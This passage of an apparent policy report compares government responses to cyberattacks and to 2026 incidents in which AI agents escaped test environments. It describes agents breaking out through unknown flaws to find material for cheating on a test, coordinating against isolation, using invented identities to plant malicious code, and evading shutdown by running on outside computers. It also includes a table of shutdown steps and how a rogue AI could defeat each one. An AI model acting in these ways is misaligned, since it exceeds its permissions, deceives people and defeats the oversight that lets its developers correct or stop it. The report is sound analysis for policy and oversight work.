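| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Insurance claims and many prescriptions nationwide, for weeks | None | Financial relief for providers | American reward offer |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Most blood testing in south-east London, for months | One, as a contributing factor | Appeal for blood donors | Police investigation |
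| St Paul, 2025 | City payments and internal systems, for weeks | None | Local emergency and National Guard | FBI investigation |

Seven cases are too few to test six explanations reliably. All seven are also famous, some partly because a government reacted, so strong responses look more common than they are. A fair sample would include hundreds of attacks like the one at Monadnock. Still, a single case can show that a factor is not enough on its own to produce a strong response, or that governments sometimes respond strongly without it.

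### Money, deaths and the number of people affected

Financial loss is the weakest of the explanations. The attack on Change Healthcare cost UnitedHealth at least $2.3 billion and left providers across the country seriously short of cash. Yet the federal government did less in response than it had after the Colonial Pipeline attack, where the ransom was far smaller. The response to NotPetya was also slow, despite the losses it caused.

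Deaths do not explain the differences either. Synnovis is the only attack in the table that officials have linked to a death, and they did so a year later, when blood testing had resumed and the attack was no longer in the news. The Colonial attack killed nobody. But none of these attacks killed a large number of people at once, so they provide little evidence of how a government would respond to one that did. The cause of death would also be much clearer after a train derailment or the poisoning of a water supply than after a delayed blood test.

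The number of people affected is a more promising explanation, depending on how they are counted. The thieves who attacked Change Healthcare took data on far more people than in any other case, but few of those people noticed anything on the day. Ireland and Costa Rica each have only about five million people, but the attacks there disrupted services for much of the country at once. The share of a country that feels the disruption in the same week may therefore matter more than the total number of victims.

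### Losing a service that nobody can replace

In most of the cases that brought emergency measures, people lost something they needed and could not easily get elsewhere. Drivers on the East Coast could not switch to another pipeline. Irish patients could not go to a public hospital outside the affected system, which was national. But when ransomware hits one American hospital, ambulances can usually drive to the next one. The longer trip delays care and sometimes leads to deaths, but to outsiders the health system still appears to be working.

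Change Healthcare is the hardest case for this explanation, because it handled claims for much of the American health system and many providers had no ready substitute. But its failure was partly hidden because providers bore much of the disruption themselves, with many pharmacists and doctors treating people without knowing when insurers would pay. If they had closed instead, the government might have responded very differently.

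When an attack takes down a basic service, the loss explains why governments rush to restore it better than it explains what they do about the attackers. Ireland and Costa Rica both put great effort into recovering from Conti's attacks, but neither could do much to the group itself. Similarly, a government attacked by a rogue AI could declare an emergency, call in the army and get its hospitals running again while every copy of the AI outside the government's networks kept running.

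### The culprit and the country it attacks

A government needs to know whom to act against. Ransomware gangs usually identify themselves because they want the victim to pay them, and investigators knew the names Conti, ALPHV and Qilin well. The WannaCry attackers did not identify themselves, and governments took seven months to publicly blame North Korea. Not having a name can therefore delay action, but having one does not explain why governments responded differently to the attacks on Colonial and Synnovis.

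Much depends on what the victim's government can do. Costa Rica has no army and no military hacking force. The United States had Cyber Command, an ally already inside REvil's servers, and a president who could call Putin. If Conti had attacked American fuel supplies and DarkSide had attacked the Costa Rican finance ministry, the outcomes for the two gangs might well have been reversed. A rogue AI that caused its worst disruption in a small or poor country could set off a national emergency there without facing a capable opponent, unless larger countries chose to help.

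Sanctions may help, but they can come late. In February 2023, Britain and the United States sanctioned seven Russians whom they linked to Conti and a related criminal operation. This was nearly two years after the attack on Ireland, and Conti had already stopped using its name.

### Timing

Costa Rica offers the clearest comparison, because two presidents dealt with the same attack. Alvarado did not declare a national emergency in his last three weeks or so in office, after the attack began. His successor, Chaves, declared one on his first day in office. The damage had grown by then, but Chaves also had less reason to play down a problem that had started under his predecessor.

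Timing may explain part of the American response to Colonial too, since officials already had a ransomware task force and a plan ready. Change Healthcare came almost three years later, by which time Americans were used to reading about ransomware. However, timing is easy to fit to any case afterwards, since other events are always going on. It would be a more convincing explanation if someone had used it to predict a response.

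American officials have a formal test for how serious a cyberattack is, but it did not predict how they responded. A 2016 presidential directive defines a "significant" incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, public confidence or public health. Agencies must form a group to coordinate the response to any incident given that label. Ihme and colleagues found that SolarWinds received it, while Colonial and Change Healthcare did not. CISA, the national cyber defence agency, probably lacked the information to decide whether Change Healthcare qualified, and UnitedHealth had resisted sharing it. The test is of little use when the victim controls the evidence. Officials also did not always wait for the label before acting, as when the president addressed the country about Colonial.

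### What the public would support

Survey experiments can separate causes that occur together in real attacks. Researchers show people made-up attacks that differ in one respect and compare their answers. The results measure public opinion, which is only one of the pressures on a government, and most of the questions are about retaliation against a foreign enemy.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described one of the first such experiments on the political science site Good Authority. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market to read about an attack on critical infrastructure. The target was a power plant, according to slides by Schneider (2018), and the nine versions of the story varied the weapon and the consequences. When the attack killed thousands of people, 62% supported retaliatory airstrikes if the weapon was nuclear, 55% if it was conventional and 42%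 if it was a cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider suggest that support was lower after a cyberattack because people may have trouble imagining such an attack, or may find it less frightening without bombs.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, used realistic television news reports instead of text in an experiment with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In the lethal versions, terrorists derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In the non-lethal versions, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attackers used either a cyberattack or conventional means. A control group saw no video. Everyone then rated their support for missile and cyber strikes against the attackers on a scale from 1 to 6.

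| What people watched | Average support for strikes |
|---|---|
| Conventional attack, seven deaths | 3.42 |
| No video | 3.33 |
| Cyberattack, seven deaths | 3.26 |
| Conventional attack, stolen money | 3.23 |
| Cyberattack, stolen money | 3.02 |

After adjusting for age, politics and other differences, Shandler and colleagues found that support was about 0.4 points lower after the non-lethal cyberattack than after the lethal conventional attack. The gap between the lethal cyberattack and the lethal conventional attack was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. They concluded that a cyberattack must cross a "lethality threshold" before people respond to it as they would to ordinary terrorism, and that anger explains the wish to retaliate after an attack better than fear does.

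The effect is real but modest, at about 8% of the length of the scale, and it came mainly from the British and Israeli respondents. Among the roughly 600 Americans, none of the differences between the videos was large enough to rule out chance, which weakens the case for using the study to explain American policy.

The lethality threshold in the experiment comes from comparing deadly attacks with a theft in which nobody lost a service. The experiment did not test whether people would respond strongly to a week without fuel or hospital appointments. Its threshold therefore also need not conflict with the real cases, even though Colonial killed nobody and drew a stronger response than Synnovis, which contributed to a death. The result for theft agrees with the record of cybercrime, in which very large thefts rarely bring more than policing.

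Two other surveys come closer to that question. In a 2017 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, 43% of Americans were more worried about damage to infrastructure and 34% about the theft of personal information. In a February 2026 POLITICO poll of people in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain, majorities called cyberattacks that shut down hospitals or power grids acts of war, including 73% of Canadians, according to *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war* (2026). However, a poll answer does not commit anyone to fighting a war, and no government has treated the attacks on Synnovis or Change Healthcare as acts of war.

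People seem to become more cautious when they have to choose a response. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey experiment in which 800 people made decisions in an imaginary international crisis. About 52% chose to calm things down, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% wanted a more aggressive response.

Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, varied several features of an attack at once. Americans generally supported answering a cyberattack with another cyberattack, and wanted a harsher response as deaths and economic damage rose. Billions of dollars in damage produced about as much support for retaliation as several deaths did, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). That counts against the idea that only lethal attacks matter, and is hard to reconcile with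 how little governments did about the attack on Change Healthcare. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military made less difference, which is consistent with most hospital attacks not moving governments to act.

The attacker's identity also mattered. Leal and Musgrave found more support for harsh retaliation against terrorist groups and foreign governments. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that support rose when Americans had died and when Republicans and Democrats agreed on who was responsible. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin argue in *Responding to Uncertainty* that much depends on how soon and how confidently a government can name the attacker. The public might therefore be hesitant if officials suspected a rogue AI but could not prove it was responsible.

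People can still demand action when they are unsure about the attacker. The control group in the three-country experiment knew nothing about any attack, yet supported strikes about as strongly as people who had watched a fatal one. To find out why, Shandler and colleagues ran a follow-up with 737 people. Those who had no details were imagining an attack that killed many people. Demands for action could therefore be strongest in the first hours of an incident and weaken once people learned that the attackers had only taken money.

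## How governments reacted when AI agents escaped in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, though nobody had told them to. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organization from start to finish on their own. Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more intrusions by their own agents, including one at an Australian government health site. Governments responded with statements, inquiries and bills.

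None of these agents was a rogue AI in the strict sense, so the incidents show only how officials react to an AI attacker when the harm is small and a company takes responsibility.

| Incident | Known harm | How long it took to identify the AI's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Public wiki, May | Agents took over an old site and impersonated an administrator | OpenAI's role became public in September, though the company appears to have known months earlier |
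| Australian health statistics portal, June | An agent read non-public data and program files | About eight weeks for OpenAI, and another month before it told the government |
| Hugging Face, July | Agents took login details, private code and some private data | Nine days |
| Three outside companies, from April | Anthropic's models entered their systems without permission | Up to about four months |

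### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the agents' full ability, and had tried to keep the agents off the open internet (OpenAI, 2026). They got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They then looked for material that would help them cheat on the test, and worked out that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might have it.

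The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. According to Techdirt, METR investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders and stopped them. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but the company did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

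OpenAI's later technical report describes how the company discovered that its own models were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents had also gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

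OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be halted. A second alert on 5 July led them to take a compromised system offline, but testing resumed on 7 July and agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the test on 20 July, and it had reportedly shut down all work with the main model family by 23 July. Although it had full access to its own computers, it overlooked another version from the same family for almost a week, before finding it and shutting it down on 29 July.

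For the five days between the two companies' announcements, the public knew of an autonomous AI attacker with no known owner. None of the other 2026 incidents came as close to a report of a rogue AI. The main bills in Congress and the Australian inquiry all came after OpenAI had identified itself. But this timing is weak evidence of how officials would treat a real rogue AI, since during those five days they could reasonably have assumed that a human criminal was directing the agents.

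### Other escapes by company and government agents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. The company found three cases since April in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems without permission. According to an opinion article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an outside supplier had left the models with internet access they should not have had, so they had not broken out of anything.

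By May, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it as a message board while they worked on their tasks. When the incident became public in early September, Congress was already considering several AI bills.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, also had an agent escape. The institute reported that the agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several human identities to try to win over one of the project's volunteers. One of the institute's security alerts exposed the attempt. The incident makes it harder to blame the escapes purely on careless companies, because this agent escaped from a public body set up to study such risks.

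### The Australian health portal

The strongest official reaction came from Australia, over an intrusion that did little damage. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

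OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

Documents tabled in parliament show that the Australian prime minister's office learned of the Medicare intrusion 92 days after it happened. Most of that time passed before OpenAI itself knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after going back through billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that.

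The email went to an inbox where the public could send security tips, and staff checked it once a day. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and, according to Bot Mutiny, first contacted OpenAI for details a week later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the email, while at the United Nations in New York. AI developers spoke to the UN Security Council about safeguards the same day (White, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026).

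OpenAI cooperated, apologising in late September and promising an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee, where Anthropic also appeared, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

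The prime minister's department (PM&C) led the government's inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised OpenAI for telling the government too late and in the wrong way, and it also criticised the government. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking, but these were not designed for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

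Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but most of the consequences for companies are still to come. The review asked the government to "consider" compulsory reporting of AI incidents. It set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. Ministers are also weighing a new offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That suggests they may doubt that existing criminal law covers such cases well. The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

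The review proposed exchanging staff with leading AI developers and encouraging them to do research in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over those companies. Like Costa Rica in 2022, Australia faced an attacker whose computers were abroad, but this time their owner wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

A human hacker who read some program files on a statistics website would be very unlikely to prompt an announcement by the prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a new law. The breach probably drew far more attention because the intruder was an AI than because of the damage it did. It also drew attention because the site belonged to the government, the agent belonged to a famous foreign company, and that company had taken a month to report what it knew. If the same agent had broken into a small Australian business and the company had reported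 it the next morning, the prime minister might never have mentioned it.

### Who acted against the agents

Companies did nearly all the work of stopping the agents. Hugging Face removed them from its systems, and OpenAI shut down the models. Services Australia repaired its website almost three months after the agent had left.

Governments wanted developers to report incidents sooner, keep a means of shutting down their models, and face penalties if they failed to do so. These measures were not a decisive response because they were aimed at companies rather than the agents themselves. They are also poor evidence that governments would tolerate a rogue AI, because by the time most officials heard about these agents, there was nothing left to suppress.

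### What the American executive did

The most relevant federal order came in June 2026, before the escapes, when President Trump told agencies to improve the security of advanced AI models and to design a way of reviewing them before release. A White House official said the agencies had finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline, but the government had not published it when the article on Lieu's website appeared on 6 August.

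Covino and colleagues describe the framework as voluntary and want the government to make clear that it also covers models a company uses only internally. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

No federal rule required OpenAI to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois have laws on advanced AI, but Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face incident probably fell below their reporting thresholds. Public knowledge of the incident therefore depended on what the companies chose to disclose. Neither Governor Newsom's September order nor Trump's August programme against cybercrime gave officials new powers over escaped agents.

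### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Homeland Security secretary may order them to | In a House committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers must tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents within seven days | Introduced, not passed |
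| FRONTIER Act | Leading developers must assess risks, undergo audits and report possible catastrophes | Introduced, with a revision outlined in November |
| Lieu's planned safety bill | Developers must meet federal standards for testing and disclosure, which states could make stricter | Not yet introduced |

The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the breach, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and cited the breach as an example. The breach gave the bill publicity and may have sped it up, much as the Colonial attack helped existing proposals against ransomware.

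The bill would not have required OpenAI to report the breach. It limits reporting to a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or a loss-of-control scenario. These events count only outside structured testing, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, which would exclude OpenAI's internal prototype. The death threshold is also high enough to exclude the attack on Synnovis, which contributed to one patient's death.

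The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company sells access to its system, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Ordinary penalties could reach $2 million a day. That is more than the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million, but a company earning ten times as much could afford the fine for a long time. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, which even a large company would find hard to ignore.

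Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would deal more directly with what went wrong in 2026. It would give developers seven days to report a security breach or safety incident, and the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. If the Act covered agents being tested and the deadline ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Australian breach by about 19 August, three weeks before it sent its email, but it would not have noticed the breach any sooner.

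Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act became part of a dispute over state laws. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding certain new duties for AI developers. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stronger protections, but its text had not appeared by the end of the month.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the weeks left before a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then, including the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar introduced, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

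The prospects for some kind of law may still be improving. In January, Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic Caucus, and Democrats will control the House. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu expects more hearings and votes and has told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated." But the Senate and the president would also have to agree to any law.

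### Warning shots or badly secured tests

Covino and colleagues call the Hugging Face breach "a clear warning shot". On this reading, governments learned that AI companies could lose track of models able to break into other organisations, yet months later they had produced mostly proposals. The Australian review described the danger similarly and predicted more incidents. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately.

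In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of AI agents capable of taking over the internet could be six to twelve months away, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

Other researchers see the escapes as a more ordinary failure. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did "exactly what they were trained to do". He called the security of the test environments extremely lax and said the agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, attributed the Hugging Face breach to negligence. If they are right, governments had little reason to treat the agents as a new kind of threat, and a mild response was proportionate.

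OpenAI's own account partly supports this view. The company had trained the internal prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its staff let testing continue after two alerts. But "extremely lax" may be too harsh, because the agents had to find unknown flaws in other companies' software to get as far as they did. Misra's description fits Anthropic's cases better, because those models used an internet connection that somebody had left open.

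A broader study, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that agents often do harm while trying to do their jobs. It examined 72 incidents in which agents had caused real-world harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker. The agent was carrying out its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live database.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the Medicare incident offline. Agents running on five current models entered the restricted part of an imitation portal in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 runs from which the researchers had removed the hazard. These agents used a login already saved in the browser, whereas OpenAI told Services Australia that its agent had got in without a private account or password. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents will use a login available to them, but much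 weaker evidence about why OpenAI's agent broke in without one.

Techdirt and other critics consider the word "rogue" misleading. It could also make an escape sound like the machine's fault and let the company off lightly, but this did not happen in Australia, where Albanese's office called the intruder "a rogue AI agent" and still asked whether OpenAI had committed a crime.

An agent can also become hard to stop while still pursuing the goal it was assigned. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, described how an agent that bends the rules to finish a task might arrange to run on an outside cloud service, where its developer could no longer switch it off.

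Misra and Guerrero-Saade make a good case that governments were right to focus on the companies, but their argument does less to justify how little governments have required of them. Governments usually respond to negligence with binding rules. Yet in early December, if an American developer's agents had repeated the Hugging Face breach during a test, the developer would still have had no federal duty to tell anyone.

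### What an owner changes

Governments could respond mildly because every one of these agents had an owner who admitted responsibility, helped investigators and could end the test. Albanese could demand an explanation from OpenAI, and Congress could threaten the company with fines. With a rogue AI, officials would have nobody to summon or fine, so they would have to stop it themselves or leave it alone. They never faced that choice in the 2026 incidents, but they can face it in crisis exercises.

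The harm was also too small to show how much would provoke a decisive response. Nobody died, and no hospital or fuel supply stopped working. If an AI caused a shutdown like those at Colonial Pipeline or Ireland's health service, governments might react as quickly as they did then, whether or not anyone knew an AI was responsible.

Governments also depended on companies for almost everything they knew. The Australian government learned of the breach from an email, and investigators connected OpenAI to Hugging Face by comparing records that only the two companies held. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July described an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model, which OpenAI named five days later. The first report of a real rogue AI might look much like that announcement.

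## Whether officials could identify a rogue AI and stop it

In 2025 RAND, a non-profit American policy research organisation, ran a crisis exercise about an attack by AI agents with no owner to contact, a problem that governments avoided in 2026. Participants wanted to fight back in every run, but their preferred first step depended on whom they blamed. Many also doubted that the government had the means to stop a rogue AI.

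### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and had two parts (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

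In the first part, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries, but nobody knows who is responsible.

The second part takes place a week later. The committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

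RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The mix varied by run, from only officials in the fourth to one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior, in the third. RAND chose many of the officials because they worked on AI or were interested in it, so they may have been readier to believe in a rogue AI than a typical cabinet would be.

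The scenario starts with far more harm than any plausible threshold for a response. Officials linked one death to the Synnovis attack and none to the Colonial Pipeline attack, whereas this attack kills 26 people in one city, and the committee is already meeting when the exercise begins. The results are evidence of how officials might respond to a catastrophe, but not of how much harm would prompt a response. To test that threshold, RAND would need a series of milder scenarios, perhaps starting with thefts of a few million dollars and no injuries.

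### How the suspected attacker changed the response

| Suspected attacker | What participants favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and moving to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Quickly locking down networks to stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

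Participants considered these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking Chinese officials to help it search the world's networks. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI have more in common, since Chinese help would be useful against both. Perhaps the worst mistake would be to blame China for something an AI had done, because the two countries might then be close to war while the AI kept spreading. Blaming an AI for something China had done would also be dangerous, since it would give a hostile government time and possibly information about American defences.

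Participants might not learn who was responsible in time, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They would strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and make plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but they would have drawbacks. Colonial's precautionary shutdown of its own pipeline caused the fuel shortage, and isolating a data centre would cut off every other customer who used it.

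Participants in all four runs also worried about a second attack. Because they were unsure whether one was coming, they favoured more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could organise a large shutdown. With nothing more precise available, they used the official list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers much of the economy.

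Participants in every run wanted to attack the rogue AI once they knew it was responsible, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet systems needed to coordinate a response. In two runs, participants also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

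### Attributing an attack to a rogue AI

RAND told participants in its exercise who was responsible after a week of game time. Real investigators have sometimes been faster. The FBI blamed North Korea within days for the October 2026 theft from Binance, but governments took nearly eight months to attribute the NotPetya cyberattack. The FBI had dealt with North Korean thefts before, whereas investigators would have no earlier cases to compare with the first rogue AI.

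Investigators would have to establish that software was choosing its own actions, which model it was, and whether anyone still controlled it. Hugging Face worked out within days that its attacker was an autonomous AI, and OpenAI's records later showed which model it was. Nobody has yet had to prove that an AI has no controller, which may be much harder. A government might deny involvement whether it had lost control of its AI weapon or was secretly directing it. A captured copy could help investigators identify the model, but they might not learn from it whether someone elsewhere could still switch off the other copies. Officials might therefore have to act on the most likely explanation without being certain.

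RAND's participants wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, trace it to its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that the people with the right skills mostly work for AI companies, so the government might have to rely on a partnership with those companies. It would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. Relying on AI companies could create a conflict of interest, because the company best able to identify an escaped model may be the one that let it escape. OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach suggests that such a company may be slow to report an escape.

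### The outages of November 2026

Real events can be more ambiguous than RAND's scenario, in which someone had clearly attacked. After a string of technical failures in November 2026, Americans were unsure whether there had been an attack.

On 11 November a fault at Microsoft interrupted email and other office tools worldwide, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) recount in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Two days later, a failure in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) the next day.

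Officials gave conflicting explanations. On the day of the grounding, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said it was not another 9/11 but would not rule out a cyberattack or an AI mishap (Loving, 2026, *Homeland Secretary Assures FAA Crisis Is ‘Not Another 9/11’*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy then blamed a contractor, L3Harris. A few days later, Mullin repeated on Fox News the theory of "one guy in the tech industry" that AI was causing the outages (Tangermann, 2026, *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*).

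By 18 November the government had a more consistent account. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated attack, a foreign state or a malign actor. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Mullin told Congress he was 98% confident that no adversary had hacked the systems, and that the FBI's deputy director said there was no indication of malicious activity.

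This account is probably right, since the companies reported different faults, such as a defect in a Microsoft network fix and a software bug at JPMorgan. But AI contributed indirectly to at least one failure. It had helped researchers find flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that work to repair those flaws had caused the NSA network to fail. Strengthening cyberdefences, one of the steps that RAND's participants would take whoever was to blame, can therefore cause an outage itself.

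The outages drew a lot of attention even though there were no reported deaths and no known attacker. Vice President JD Vance pulled out of a conference to attend meetings about them, and shoppers panic-bought essentials, according to *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026). *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) describes growing criticism of how the government was handling the problem. But the government's practical response was mild. Mullin planned a call with companies about warning their customers before large upgrades, and stressed that the government was not pressuring them.

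RAND's participants responded to uncertainty by favouring more aggressive measures, while the real officials mostly tried to reassure people. That difference is reasonable, because malfunctions are far more common than attacks. Suppose that one in every 1,000 large outages was caused by a rogue AI, and that a test caught 90% of those cases but gave a false alarm for 5% of ordinary failures. Among 100,000 outages, the test would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

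Officials are right to suspect a malfunction first, but this could delay their response to a real attack. They also have reason not to raise an alarm too early. In *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, Watford (2026) reports that some emergency specialists think false alarms make people less likely to trust genuine warnings. Rumours make this worse. In *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, Sabin (2026) reports that suspected bots of unknown origin drove nearly a third of the conspiratorial talk about the outages. If officials did find a rogue AI, they would have to convince people who had already heard a cabinet member blame AI for failures that seem to have been ordinary faults.

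The following week, news reports revealed a genuine attack, in which someone had broken into an unclassified CIA system. It was not clear who was responsible. The attack caused no visible disruption. The most disruptive events of the month, including the aviation failure that stopped people from travelling, were apparently accidents.

### Six steps for shutting down an AI

A government that identified a rogue AI would still need the means to stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an October 2026 Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, lists six steps people could take, from the most precise to the most damaging.

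| Step | Who would take it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its logins | Its developer or a cloud provider | The AI has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Its developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
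| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force companies to cut its network connections | Internet and data centre companies | Officials must reach every company that connects it, using unsuitable or untested legal powers |
| 6. Cut off its electricity | A utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI has computers abroad |

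The incidents of 2026 mainly involved the first three steps, and even these did not go smoothly. OpenAI has since overhauled its emergency procedures and wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An automatic shutdown could save time, but neither it nor the AI Kill Switch Act would stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

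Axios points out that the most powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not shut the system down. President Trump, however, has suggested that a simple device ("We'll have a little gear. Boom.") would be enough to stop a dangerous machine.

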